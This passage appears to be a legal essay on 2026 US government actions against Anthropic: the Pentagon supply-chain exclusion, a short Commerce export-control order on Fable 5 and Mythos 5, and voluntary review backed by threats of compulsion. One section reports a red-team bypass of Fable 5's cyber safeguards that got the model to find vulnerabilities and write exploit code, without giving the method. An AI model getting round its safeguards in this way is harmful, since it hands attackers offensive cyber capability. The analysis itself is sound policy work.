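Lin relied heavily on the government's own words. Hegseth had accused Anthropic of "a master class in arrogance" and Trump had called it a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY". Michael's memo said the risk had increased partly because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The two restrictions had been in place for two years without causing security concerns, and the punishment came a day after Amodei's public refusal. Lin thought Michael's later email about a deal also showed that he did not really regard Anthropic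 as a saboteur.

The D.C. Circuit majority drew the opposite conclusion from the continuing negotiations. Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years without suffering for it, and the Pentagon had kept trying to do business with the company after its leaders published their views. In the majority's view, the Pentagon excluded Anthropic because the company rejected a contract term that officials considered essential. The judges had leaned this way since April, when they refused to suspend the exclusion during the case. In their order, reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026), they described a refusal by Anthropic as "the impetus for the determination".

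The rulings differ partly because the courts were judging different measures. The D.C. Circuit had to consider only the removal of Claude from military systems, which the contract dispute plausibly explains. Lin was also judging Trump's order to agencies with no military role and Hegseth's attempt to stop contractors from having any dealings with Anthropic. Those measures did little to protect weapons systems and look much more like punishment. Even so, the majority's finding of no causal connection is hard to reconcile with Michael's memo, which gave the company's public statements as one reason for treating it as a risk.

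### What remains in force

Lin permanently enjoined the broader measures and the section 3252 designation, but the Pentagon may still lawfully end its contracts with Anthropic. The D.C. Circuit's ruling lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defence work, so in practice the government needed to win under only one of the two statutes to keep the exclusion.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse still listed it as ongoing in mid-November. An appeal against Lin's preliminary injunction had been on hold while the parties waited for the D.C. Circuit to rule. In October, another article in The National Law Review reported no further action in California after the permanent injunction.

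If the full court adopts Henderson's reading of "manipulate", the Pentagon will need evidence that Anthropic might secretly subvert Claude, and it has not yet produced any. Congress could get the same result by adding the word "adversary" to the 2018 Act. On urgency and retaliation, the judges applied the same Constitution but differed over how far to trust the Pentagon's account of its reasons, so the statutes' different wording does not explain that disagreement.

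## The export-control order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The Pentagon's exclusion left Anthropic free to sell Claude to everyone outside defence work. In June 2026 the Commerce Department issued an order restricting access for the company's ordinary customers too, using export-control law, which limits what Americans may send abroad. Rozenshtein describes this as the first time officials had enforced export controls to restrict access to an AI model. The order lasted eighteen days, and no court ruled on it.

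Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both run on the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity.

Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June. It would need a licence to export or transfer Fable 5 or Mythos 5 "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to a Bloomberg report in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). A foreign person is, roughly, anyone who is neither an American citizen nor a permanent resident, so the order covered engineers on work visas in Anthropic's own offices. Lutnick threatened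 criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary.

The Atlantic Council, a think tank, says Anthropic reportedly had as little as ninety minutes to comply. The company switched both models off for everyone that evening. On 26 June Lutnick let organisations on an approved list use Mythos 5 again. He withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 was publicly available again the next day.

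### Two accounts of the bypass

Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, had reported a way round some of Fable 5's safeguards. Their method got the model to identify software vulnerabilities, which attackers can sometimes exploit. According to Rasser's *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (2026), Amazon's chief executive reportedly passed the findings to the Treasury Secretary.

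David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, gave the fullest version of the government's account, in remarks that Rozenshtein summarises. Sacks said the bypass made a cyber weapon workable. He said that officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused, putting a consumer product ahead of safety. According to the Atlantic Council, an unnamed White House official told Politico that the administration had turned to export controls only after pleading with Anthropic for hours to cooperate.

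That evening, Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the government had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass. It said the demonstration it had reviewed found a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known. Anthropic also said that before the launch, its own staff, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards without finding a *universal* bypass, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities.

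In a more detailed account on 30 June, Anthropic added that in one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. But in Anthropic's tests, three other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same vulnerabilities, and all eight models that the company tried on the exploit could write the same demonstration. The Atlantic Council reports that more than a hundred cybersecurity leaders made much the same argument in an open letter.

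These tests are the most specific evidence published, though Anthropic ran them itself and had a great deal of money at stake. They suggest that the reported bypass gave attackers little they couldn't get elsewhere. They don't settle whether someone could have used the same weakness, with more work, to reach the underlying model's rarer abilities. Anthropic says Mythos 5 finds and exploits vulnerabilities better than any other model. Nobody has publicly shown that the bypass gave access to those abilities, and Anthropic says it did not.

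The dispute over Anthropic's cooperation is harder to judge. The administration says the company refused to act, while Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding. Neither side has published the messages they exchanged in the hours before the letter.

### The provisions Lutnick cited

Lutnick acted under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the main statute for controlling *dual-use* items, which have both civilian and military uses. Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Act through the Export Administration Regulations. The letter to Anthropic was an *"is informed" letter*, in which the department tells one company that it now needs a licence for a given export. The requirement takes effect immediately, without public consultation.

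Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to stop chips and chip-making equipment from reaching particular buyers in China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that public restrictions often follow. Commerce sent Nvidia a letter about selling its best AI chips to China in August 2022 and issued a general rule that October. Just Security called the breadth of the Anthropic order unprecedented because it covered every foreign national rather than particular buyers.

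The first provision Lutnick cited was section 4817(b)(1) of title 50 of the US Code, which concerns emerging technologies. Congress set out a sequence. Under subsection (a), the president must run a regular process with the Commerce, Defense, Energy and State departments to identify emerging and foundational technologies "essential to the national security", as the U.S. Code's *Requirements to identify and control the export of emerging and foundational technologies* puts it. The extract in FindLaw lists what the officials must weigh:

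- how the technology is developing abroad;
- what controls would do to its development in the United States;
- whether controls would actually limit its spread to other countries.

They must also give the public notice and a chance to comment. Subsection (b) applies only after these steps. Under it, the Commerce Secretary must control technology "identified pursuant to subsection (a)" and may use interim controls, "such as by informing a person that a license is required", according to the text in LegalFix.

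Congress plainly approved of letters to individual companies, but the letters are for technology that officials have already identified. "Interim" most naturally refers to the wait between identifying a technology and publishing a full rule for it. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had been available for three days, too short for a comment period on those two models, so Commerce would have to argue that someone had already identified frontier AI as a class.

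If the government had completed the section 4817 process for frontier models in general, the section would be one of the clearest examples in American law of a general finding that authorises an order against one company. Commerce asked the public in 2018 whether AI might count as an emerging technology, but that request did not identify it as one. Commerce came nearest to a decision about frontier models as a class in January 2025, when President Biden's AI Diffusion Rule put the unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10^26 operations on the control list. The Trump administration rescinded the rule in May 2025, saying it would have stifled American innovation. Thirteen months later, it restricted one company's models by letter, without relying on a general rule for frontier models.

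Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told a House committee in July that the order had gone through no interagency review and had not required one. According to S&P Global (2026), he was referring to the review in which the State, Defense and Energy departments normally examine a company's application for an export licence, and he said that "is informed" letters need no such sign-off. He may well be right, but that doesn't answer whether the separate process in section 4817 had ever covered these models. Two Democratic and two Republican members of the House had reasonably asked Lutnick that question in June, although their letter, the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), gave the wrong subsection for the process.

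### Military intelligence and everyone else

Lutnick's second provision, section 744.22 of the regulations, doesn't depend on the process for emerging technologies. It dates from 2021 and bars anyone from exporting an item without a licence if they know it is intended for a *military-intelligence end use*, which broadly means supporting the intelligence arm of a country's armed forces. It applies to Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia, Venezuela and a few heavily restricted countries such as Iran.

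Under paragraph (b), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can require a licence by letter when it sees an "unacceptable risk" that an item will be used for or diverted to such purposes, according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5*. The exporter need not know of any such plan. BIS's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses* confirms that the section covers any item subject to the regulations, so it made no difference that the models were not on the control list.

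This section fits the order better than section 4817 does, except in the countries it covers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the section concerns military intelligence in a short list of countries, while the order covered foreign nationals from every country. Lutnick did not explain which military-intelligence use he feared, and it is hard to see how a Canadian programmer working for an American company in Canada would be involved in such a use.

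The government's best answer is the risk of diversion. A Chinese intelligence officer could open an account through a company in Singapore, and Anthropic admitted that it couldn't tell who its users were, so a licence requirement for China alone would have been easy to get round. When Lutnick relaxed the order two weeks later, he described his department's work as an evaluation of "diversion risks", so this was probably his reasoning from the start.

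This is a decent argument for a wide order, but it doesn't justify everything the order covered. Anthropic knew who its own foreign employees were, and some of them might have been needed to repair the safeguards. Allied governments had also been using Mythos to look for weaknesses in their critical systems. On 26 June Lutnick exempted the foreign employees of Anthropic and of the approved organisations. Commerce may have needed the two weeks to vet them, but the exemption shows that a narrower order was workable.

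Another reported motive would fit section 744.22 much more closely. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent by Blocking Mythos?* (Hoefer, 2026) mentions a report that officials feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos and might copy it. If that was the real concern, the case would involve both a listed country and a risk of diversion. But the report had a single source, and Anthropic says the government never raised the matter.

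### What Anthropic exported

Even if the danger was real, Lutnick could require an export licence only for an export. A company may not be exporting anything when a person in Paris gets an answer from a model on an American server. Rozenshtein considers whether Commerce might have meant to control the model's weights, its outputs or access to the running model.

The weights are the easiest case, because sending that file of numbers abroad would be an export on any reading. Commerce could also treat releasing the weights to a foreign employee in California as a *deemed export*, since releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States counts as an export to that person's country. The deemed-export rule leaves out *object code*, the version of a program that a computer runs, and a developer could argue that weights are more like object code than source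 code. But the Diffusion Rule classed weights as technology, and both Rozenshtein and the Harvard essay treat them that way.

The essay suggests that Anthropic might avoid a control on weights through an exception for widely disseminated software, but that seems unlikely to work for weights the company keeps secret. In any case, the control would barely have affected the public, because Fable 5's users never receive the weights. It would mainly have restricted Anthropic's foreign staff.

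A model's outputs reach its users. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use controlled items, and Rozenshtein thinks this arguably includes an answer that helps someone build a tool for cyberattacks. This theory is attractive because it connects the legal power to the harm, and it would support an order to keep certain answers from foreign users. But the existing controls on hacking technology make exceptions for vulnerability reporting and for responding to attacks, and much of what Fable 5 reportedly produced looks like vulnerability reporting.

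According to the Harvard Law Review, Lutnick did not mention the models' outputs or name any controlled item that those outputs might help to develop. He required a licence for the models themselves. Rozenshtein observes that to justify banning all foreign use because some answers were dangerous, Lutnick would have had to show that Anthropic's filters could not separate those answers from the rest.

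That leaves access to the running model, which hundreds of millions of people lost. Commerce's past positions weigh against treating this access as an export. A deemed export requires a "release". In a 2016 rule, BIS explained that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release, and neither is potential access to technology, because it reveals nothing. Someone who uses Fable 5 sees none of its weights, architecture or source code. BIS has also treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations.

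Commerce could reply that a user can learn a lot about a model by questioning it. In *distillation*, a rival sends a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has often accused Chinese laboratories of doing this to Claude. The Harvard essay compares distillation with reverse engineering. A skilled programmer can, with much work, reconstruct source code from object code, yet the rules do not treat giving object code to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export. By the same reasoning, the possibility of distillation shouldn't make giving a foreigner access to a chatbot a deemed export. The comparison is persuasive for a user who asks a few hundred questions, but less so for a laboratory that runs thousands of accounts to copy the model. Commerce could, however, have aimed an order at such laboratories without including everyone else.

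In January 2026 the House passed a bill to address this gap, the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners who use controlled American technology over a network. Its supporters were mostly worried about Chinese companies renting advanced chips in American data centres. Rozenshtein infers that the House thought existing law did not cover remote access. One chamber's vote in 2026 is weak evidence of what Congress meant in 2018, though that view matches how Commerce had long read its own rules. If the bill became law, Commerce would have a much better claim that foreign use of a controlled model needs a licence, but it would still need grounds for controlling that model.

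Rozenshtein called the legal framework "facially plausible", while the Harvard essay called the order's legal backing "novel and uncertain". The two views are closer than those phrases suggest, because Rozenshtein was describing the framework as a whole and also doubted that remote use is an export. Commerce had a strong case for keeping the weights in American hands, an arguable case for controlling dangerous outputs, and a weak case for controlling ordinary use, which accounted for nearly all of the order's effect. The emergency-powers statute might not have helped, because it has an exception for informational materials.

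Lutnick's letter required a licence for exports and transfers of the models, including deemed exports. If answering a prompt is not an export, the letter did not forbid Anthropic from serving foreign customers, and the company did not have to switch anything off. But few lawyers would have advised it to rely on that reading on a Friday evening, when it risked criminal penalties. Commerce also seems to have thought that the letter covered access. On 26 June Lutnick wrote that he would permit "certain trusted partners to access the Claude Mythos 5 Model" (quoted in Reddie 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*).

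### Why the courts might not have helped

These arguments would normally do well in court, because under *Loper Bright* judges decide for themselves what a statute means, but they are weaker against an export-control order. The Supreme Court based *Loper Bright* on the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law under which people sue federal agencies, and Congress exempted decisions under the Export Control Reform Act from most of that law. Because of the exemption, a developer also can't ask a court to set aside an order as arbitrary and capricious.

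A company can still bring constitutional claims or argue that officials went entirely beyond their powers, though the second kind of claim rarely succeeds. In 2022 the D.C. Circuit heard one from a Chinese textile company that Commerce had put on an export blacklist over alleged forced labour. The company needed to show that officials had broken a clear and mandatory command in the statute, and it could not.

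By that standard, the argument about "release" may be less useful than its prominence suggests. It depends on how Commerce reads its own technical regulations, and a judge could find that reading mistaken without finding it lawless. The sequence in section 4817 looks more like a clear command, but government lawyers could rely instead on section 744.22, which rests on the department's broader licensing powers. Anthropic might have had a better chance with a due process claim. In *Ralls*, the D.C. Circuit required officials to show a company the unclassified evidence even though no court could review their conclusion. The government would answer that nobody has a protected right to trade with foreigners, but that argument is less convincing when an order also shuts down a company's service at home.

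Anthropic did not sue, but one of its customers, Legion LegalTech, did. Legion is an American company that makes software for litigators and employs Canadian developers who work from Canada. On 23 June it filed a case in the federal court in Washington, saying that it had lost "the latest tool at the center of its development instantaneously", according to Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*. Legion argued that the order exceeded the Export Control Reform Act and every other statute that might support it.

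It also relied on the major questions doctrine, as Rasser notes. Although an order about two models seems too narrow for that doctrine, the theory behind the order is much broader. If answering a foreigner's request over the internet is an export, Commerce could require licences for most of the American software industry's foreign business. A judge might have worried more about that than about Fable 5. The government could have replied that the doctrine has less force in foreign affairs, which the tariff ruling left open to argument.

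*Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted* (Sawicki, 2026) reported on 7 July that Legion dropped the case after Lutnick lifted the order. Courts sometimes hear a dispute after it has ended if the same thing could happen again and would again be over before a judge could rule. Legion might have met that test, since Lutnick had kept the power to reimpose the controls, but it would have had to pay for a long case about a product it could already use. Anthropic had even less reason to litigate. It had recently filed confidentially to sell shares to the public, and negotiation restored its models faster than most lawsuits could have. An order this short can therefore do serious damage without a court ruling on whether it was lawful.

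### How Anthropic got its models back

Access to Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, was restored first, though only for some users. In his letter of 26 June, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, Lutnick lifted the licence requirement for organisations named in an annex and for their foreign employees. He said that appropriate safeguards were in place and that he could change the list "at any time". The controls on Fable 5 remained for four more days. Commerce could manage the risk from Mythos 5 by choosing who used it, but Fable 5 was meant for the general public, so the department had to be satisfied that the model's own safeguards were adequate.

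Anthropic trained a new *classifier*, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests. The company says the classifier stops the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, but also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards, quick warnings about serious bypasses, and staff and computing power for joint research.

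*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Lutnick's letter lifting the controls lists three commitments by Anthropic: to look for and deal with security risks, to work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models, and to report malicious activity. Commerce could restore the restrictions if Anthropic broke these commitments or if circumstances changed. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* said it was not immediately clear which changes had persuaded officials.

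None of these conditions required Anthropic to check anyone's nationality. Fable 5 went back on sale worldwide, to the kinds of users Lutnick had cut off, after a repair to its safeguards that applied to Americans and foreigners alike. The order seems to have worked as a product recall under export law. American law has no recall power for AI models, which would explain why the legal categories fitted so badly.

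Recalls under the drug and aviation statutes give the maker some idea of what it must fix. Commerce, by contrast, had published no criteria for lifting the order, and the House members asked Lutnick what criteria he would use and who would decide. Anthropic eventually agreed to cooperate on models it had not yet built. No recall statute would ordinarily let an official demand that as a condition of returning a repaired product to the market.

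The government still had influence over Mythos 5 after withdrawing the order. Lutnick announced that nobody needed a licence for the model anymore, but Anthropic said the same day that it was still coordinating with officials on which further partners could have the model.

### A narrow order and a common weakness

Lutnick's order named two models, so in form it was directed at particular products. It is less clear whether he had a finding about those products. The House members asked which tests supported the order, who ran them, whether other models had the same capability, and whether Commerce had judged all the models by the same standard.

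Kessler gave a partial answer in July, saying the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but "on our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model." Asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said that job belonged to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of Commerce that tests frontier models. S&P Global's account of the hearing gives no date or results for such an evaluation.

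Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers tested both the original safeguards and the new ones and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If that is accurate, the experts Kessler pointed to thought well of the safeguards Fable 5 had when Lutnick acted. The researchers could still have judged those safeguards inadequate for such a capable model, or have formed their opinion only after the order. CAISI's own report would settle this, but the public has only Anthropic's description of the researchers' views.

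Hoefer, a government relations strategist, distinguishes two ways to decide when a model needs controlling. Officials can ask how much the model adds to what an adversary could already do, or they can act whenever a model has a dangerous capability, however common that capability is. Anthropic's comparison with other models is a strong defence under the first approach. I think it also matters under the second, because officials who act on capability alone should restrict every model with that capability. The government reportedly had no plans to put similar export controls on comparable models.

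The government could answer that Anthropic itself described the underlying model as better at hacking than any other. On that view, only Fable 5's safeguards kept that capability from the public, and even a small failure was a reason to worry about a larger one. This is the best argument for the order, and it is specific to Anthropic. The FAA grounded the 737 MAX on similarly incomplete evidence, because two crashes had "some similarities", but it published what it had found and said what still needed investigating.

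It is unclear how much one narrow bypass proves. Anthropic says that every safeguard in the industry has similar narrow weaknesses, and that applying the government's standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases. The company has an interest in saying so, but if it is right, the finding that someone got around this model's safeguards is a general one, even though it names one company's model. The Fifth Circuit objected to condemning a whole chemical for one bad use, and a similar objection applies here. To single out Fable 5, Commerce needed evidence that bypassing its safeguards gave an attacker something that other models did not. The published tests suggest that it gave no such advantage, and any contrary evidence the government holds remains private.

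The most likely explanation is that officials were already worried about AI models that can hack, and a report about one such model, from a company they trusted, persuaded them to act within a day. Political hostility may also have contributed, and Hegseth publicly celebrated the order. But Anthropic was not the only developer under pressure, since OpenAI also limited the release of GPT-5.6 that month at the government's request.

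The public record doesn't show how much each of these counted, whether anyone in government reproduced Amazon's result before 5:21 pm on 12 June, whether fear of a China-linked group played any part, or what exactly officials asked Anthropic to do first. The Atlantic Council has proposed that BIS restrict a model only on a written finding from CAISI, that a finding of broad, ongoing harm go to the relevant congressional committees within 48 hours, and that an emergency order expire after 30 days unless new evidence supports renewing it. Under these rules, the order against Fable 5 would still have ended well within the 30-day limit, but Congress would have had the government's evidence by 14 June.

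## Voluntary review backed by threats of compulsion

Anthropic got Fable 5 back on sale partly by promising officials early access to models it had not yet built, though no statute required this. Much of what American AI developers did for the government in 2026 came about through requests, pledges and warnings. If a developer consents, officials need neither a legal power nor a finding about its model. But a developer may consent because it fears what will happen otherwise, and American courts treat some threats as unlawful even when no order follows.

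### Two demands on Anthropic

In his February ultimatum, Hegseth threatened to exclude Anthropic as a supply-chain risk or, perhaps, to order it under the Defense Production Act to supply Claude on the Pentagon's terms. Amodei replied that the threats contradicted each other, since one treated Claude as a danger to national security and the other treated it as essential. Hegseth excluded Anthropic and never used the Act, so no court considered whether the Act could have compelled Anthropic to comply. Commerce Department rules let a supplier refuse a priority defence order if the buyer will not accept the supplier's usual terms of sale. Anthropic could have argued that its two remaining restrictions were such terms, although it had already dropped its other restrictions, which would have weakened the argument.

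By late spring the government was pressing Anthropic to restrict access to its Mythos model. In April the company had given an early version only to a few dozen security vendors, technology companies and government users, under a programme called Project Glasswing, because it thought the model was too dangerous for the public. When Anthropic then wanted to include more companies, the White House refused, according to Zvi's *The AI Ad-Hoc Prior Restraint Era Begins*, and Anthropic accepted the refusal. Zvi doubted that the White House had any legal say. He also wrote that the European Union had been pressing for access for its key firms, and that Anthropic had wanted to agree.

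The refusal may have been wise, since a model that finds old flaws in widely used software is dangerous if used carelessly. But it also kept the model from companies that wanted to fix those flaws. Neil Chilson, a technology policy analyst whom Zvi cites, thought this refusal did little harm but set a bad precedent, because informal decisions favour well-connected companies and can be worse than formal regulation. A formal order would at least have needed a legal basis that Anthropic could dispute.

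### Executive Order 14409

In May the administration was considering a mandatory review of frontier models. On 2 June President Trump signed a milder measure, Executive Order 14409. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reports that an earlier draft asked for 90 days' access to new models before release, and the final order asks for up to 30.

The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days to develop classified tests of how well AI models can hack. After consulting other officials, the director of the National Security Agency sets the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model", and so largely decides which models the order covers. A developer may then ask whether its model qualifies, let the government examine it for up to 30 days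 before giving it to other trusted partners, and help officials choose those partners. This last step would make what happened in the Mythos episode a regular procedure.

The order imposes no penalty on a developer that declines review. Under the order, officials can use test evidence to make a finding about a particular model, but the finding creates no duty. This is almost the reverse of the Clean Air Act, under which a finding about a whole class of pollutants obliges the government to regulate.

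The order also disclaims any power to create "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models, but this gives developers limited protection. The disclaimer covers only what that section of the order authorises, another clause preserves all existing agency powers, and a third prevents anyone from enforcing the order against the government. Ten days later, the Commerce Department required licences for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 under export-control law, and Anthropic could not have used the disclaimer to stop it.

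A law firm's article on Mondaq calls the review "not-so 'voluntary'". It says that Anthropic had shown the government its model before release and worked with officials to reduce the risks, and still received the export order. If so, cooperating did not protect Anthropic from compulsion, and other developers had reason to cooperate more. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*, expected that the framework could become a foundation for more substantial federal oversight.

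Developers can have their own good reasons to accept a review. Britain's AI Security Institute has no power to demand access to models, and Zvi says companies cooperate with it because its tests are useful. *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) reports that the US Commerce Department has reviewed leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Any of these companies might welcome testers who know about threats that it does not.

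Outsiders have little means of telling willing cooperation from coerced cooperation. Three months after the order, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) was still asking Trump to publish the framework. According to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), the Commerce Department's testing centre, formerly CAISI, has stopped publishing its research and has no permanent leader, and two former officials said the White House had asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Some people hope closer ties to the White House will increase the centre's budget, which is only $10 million a year. But the centre's results are the most obvious evidence for any future order against a model, and a judge would trust them less if the White House had influenced them.

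### The Accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, with Greg Brockman for OpenAI, signed the White House Accord. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes its four commitments at length. Each company will:

- monitor its models for dangerous capabilities and keep them from hacking into other systems;
- give an internal team the job of checking that this monitoring works;
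- have an outside auditor or evaluator check it too;
- appoint an independent board committee to receive the reports and see that the company fixes any problems.

Trump called the Accord "morally binding". Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the Accord names no government auditor or common testing method. The signatories did accept that it "may make sense to codify these steps" later.

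Existing law still gives the Accord a little force. If a signatory falsely tells customers that an outside auditor has checked its controls, the FTC can act, and investors might sue if the company makes a similar claim to them. Administration officials told Curi that outside audits and reports to boards carry severe consequences under securities law. That threat would deter companies from lying about their controls, but a company that honestly described weak controls would break no promise to investors.

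Five days after the signing, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate AI policy. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI.) Its leaders are Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence; Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC; Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who wrote the memo against Anthropic; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. The Force has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*). But some of its leaders have plenty of such authority in their other jobs, and the FTC was already investigating the main developers. According to the National Law Review, the Justice Department has since set up its own task force to organise criminal and civil enforcement involving AI and to act as the department's main contact with the Force.

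The Force adopted its charter on 15 October. This started a 120-day period, ending on 12 February 2027, for deciding how the government should handle AI. The Force also agreed to commission a separate report from the president's science advisers on three subjects: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and "model control and accountability". According to the White House, the meeting did not cover new laws or rules. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) also reports that the Force's leaders had warned AI companies that week that "delayed notification" and "inadequate corrective action" would "not be tolerated". Michael is to build a system for developers to warn the government of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks, whereas California needed a statute to require such reports.

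The Force's latest public step was a meeting between its members and the Accord's signatories on 3 December. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) says the companies agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January. Their board committees "will aim" to meet by 31 January as well. Both sides also repeated the government's assessment that recent AI discoveries affecting cryptography "do not present an immediate and widespread threat", which is the closest the Force has come so far to a general finding.

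### What the risk report could do

Officials could give the science advisers' report legal effect only by connecting it to a statute. The best candidate is section 4817's process for identifying emerging technologies, which Commerce may have skipped before it wrote to Anthropic in June. A report that frontier models threaten national security could start that process. If the departments then completed it, Commerce would have a much firmer basis for its next letter to one company.

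Trump could also cite the report in declaring an emergency under IEEPA, but the law requires a threat from abroad, and a San Francisco developer losing control of its own model is hard to describe as one. Congress could go further by passing a law that imposes duties based on the report's conclusions.

The report might also help a developer that receives an order. If the advisers conclude that all frontier models have weak safeguards, the developer can ask why its rivals did not receive orders too.

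### When a threat becomes unlawful

The leading case on informal pressure is *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963). Rhode Island had set up a commission to protect young people from indecent books. The commission could not ban books or prosecute anyone, but it sent distributors lists of objectionable titles, thanked them in advance for their cooperation and reminded them that it could recommend prosecutions. After a police officer visited the main distributor to ask what he had done about the books, the distributor stopped selling them. The Supreme Court held that this was censorship, because people do not lightly disregard officials' "thinly veiled threats" of prosecution.

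The Court applied the same principle unanimously in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024). Maria Vullo, New York's insurance regulator, had found real violations in insurance that the National Rifle Association promoted. The NRA alleged that she privately offered Lloyd's, the insurance market, leniency over other violations if it stopped insuring gun groups. The justices held that officials may criticise and persuade but may not threaten adverse action to punish or suppress speech. To decide whether an official has made such a threat, courts consider the official's power over the recipient, the wording and tone, whether the recipient understood it as a threat, and whether the official mentioned consequences. The ruling left Vullo free to punish the violations as long as she did not use them as leverage against the NRA's advocacy.

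Hegseth's February ultimatum would easily pass most of that test, because he had power over Anthropic's contracts, set a deadline and named the consequences. The claim would be weakest on speech, because he wanted a contract term, and government buyers often threaten to leave if they do not get the terms they want. Anthropic could answer that its restrictions expressed its views on surveillance and autonomous weapons. But Judge Lin and the D.C. Circuit disagreed about whether even the later punishment was retaliation for the company's advocacy, and a claim about the threat alone would have been harder to win.

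The public record on Mythos shows a refusal and the company's compliance, but no threat. A judge could infer a threat from the White House's power over Anthropic, which was already fighting the Pentagon in court. Even so, officials were worried about hacking, and the government's case is strongest when it restricts what a model can do.

Michael came much closer to an open threat in October. Stan (2026), *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*, reports that Michael called export controls an appropriate tool for keeping labs in line and said the executive had many others, including Justice Department enforcement. As an example, he said Anthropic refused to pull back a jailbroken model and was under export controls within two hours. Anthropic calls that order, issued in June, a misunderstanding. *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*, the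 interview as published by The Information, describes his position more strongly, as a vow. Michael does not run export controls, but that does not distinguish him from Rhode Island's commission, which did not run the police.

Whether such a threat is lawful depends on what "cooperate" means. If officials used it to change what a model says about politics, *Bantam Books* would apply almost directly. If they used it to get a security flaw fixed, the First Amendment would probably give the company little help, and a court would have to ask whether officials had the power they were threatening to use. Officials routinely warn companies of lawful enforcement. But export controls exist to control what reaches foreigners, so threatening a company with them over a late domestic incident report would stretch that power badly.

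### Why few companies would sue

In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), two states and five social media users complained that federal officials had pressed platforms to remove posts about COVID-19 and elections. Despite a record of more than 26,000 pages, the Supreme Court ruled against them 6–3, without deciding whether the pressure was lawful. It found that the platforms had their own reasons to remove posts, and that the plaintiffs had not shown that officials caused particular removals or were likely to cause more. Justice Alito, dissenting, thought at least one user had shown enough to sue.

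A company left out of Project Glasswing would face the same problem, because Anthropic had its own reasons to limit access to Mythos. Legion, the software firm that sued over the June order, at least had a letter to use as evidence. Anthropic could more easily show who had pressured it, but to get an injunction it would need evidence that the pressure was likely to continue, and it would be suing officials whose goodwill it needs for its next release. The prospect of damages also offers little incentive to sue. Since 2022 the Supreme Court has refused to let people seek damages from federal officials for retaliating against their speech. That rule does not cover state officials such as Vullo, but an appeals court still granted her immunity in 2025.

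### Cato's criticism and the administration's case

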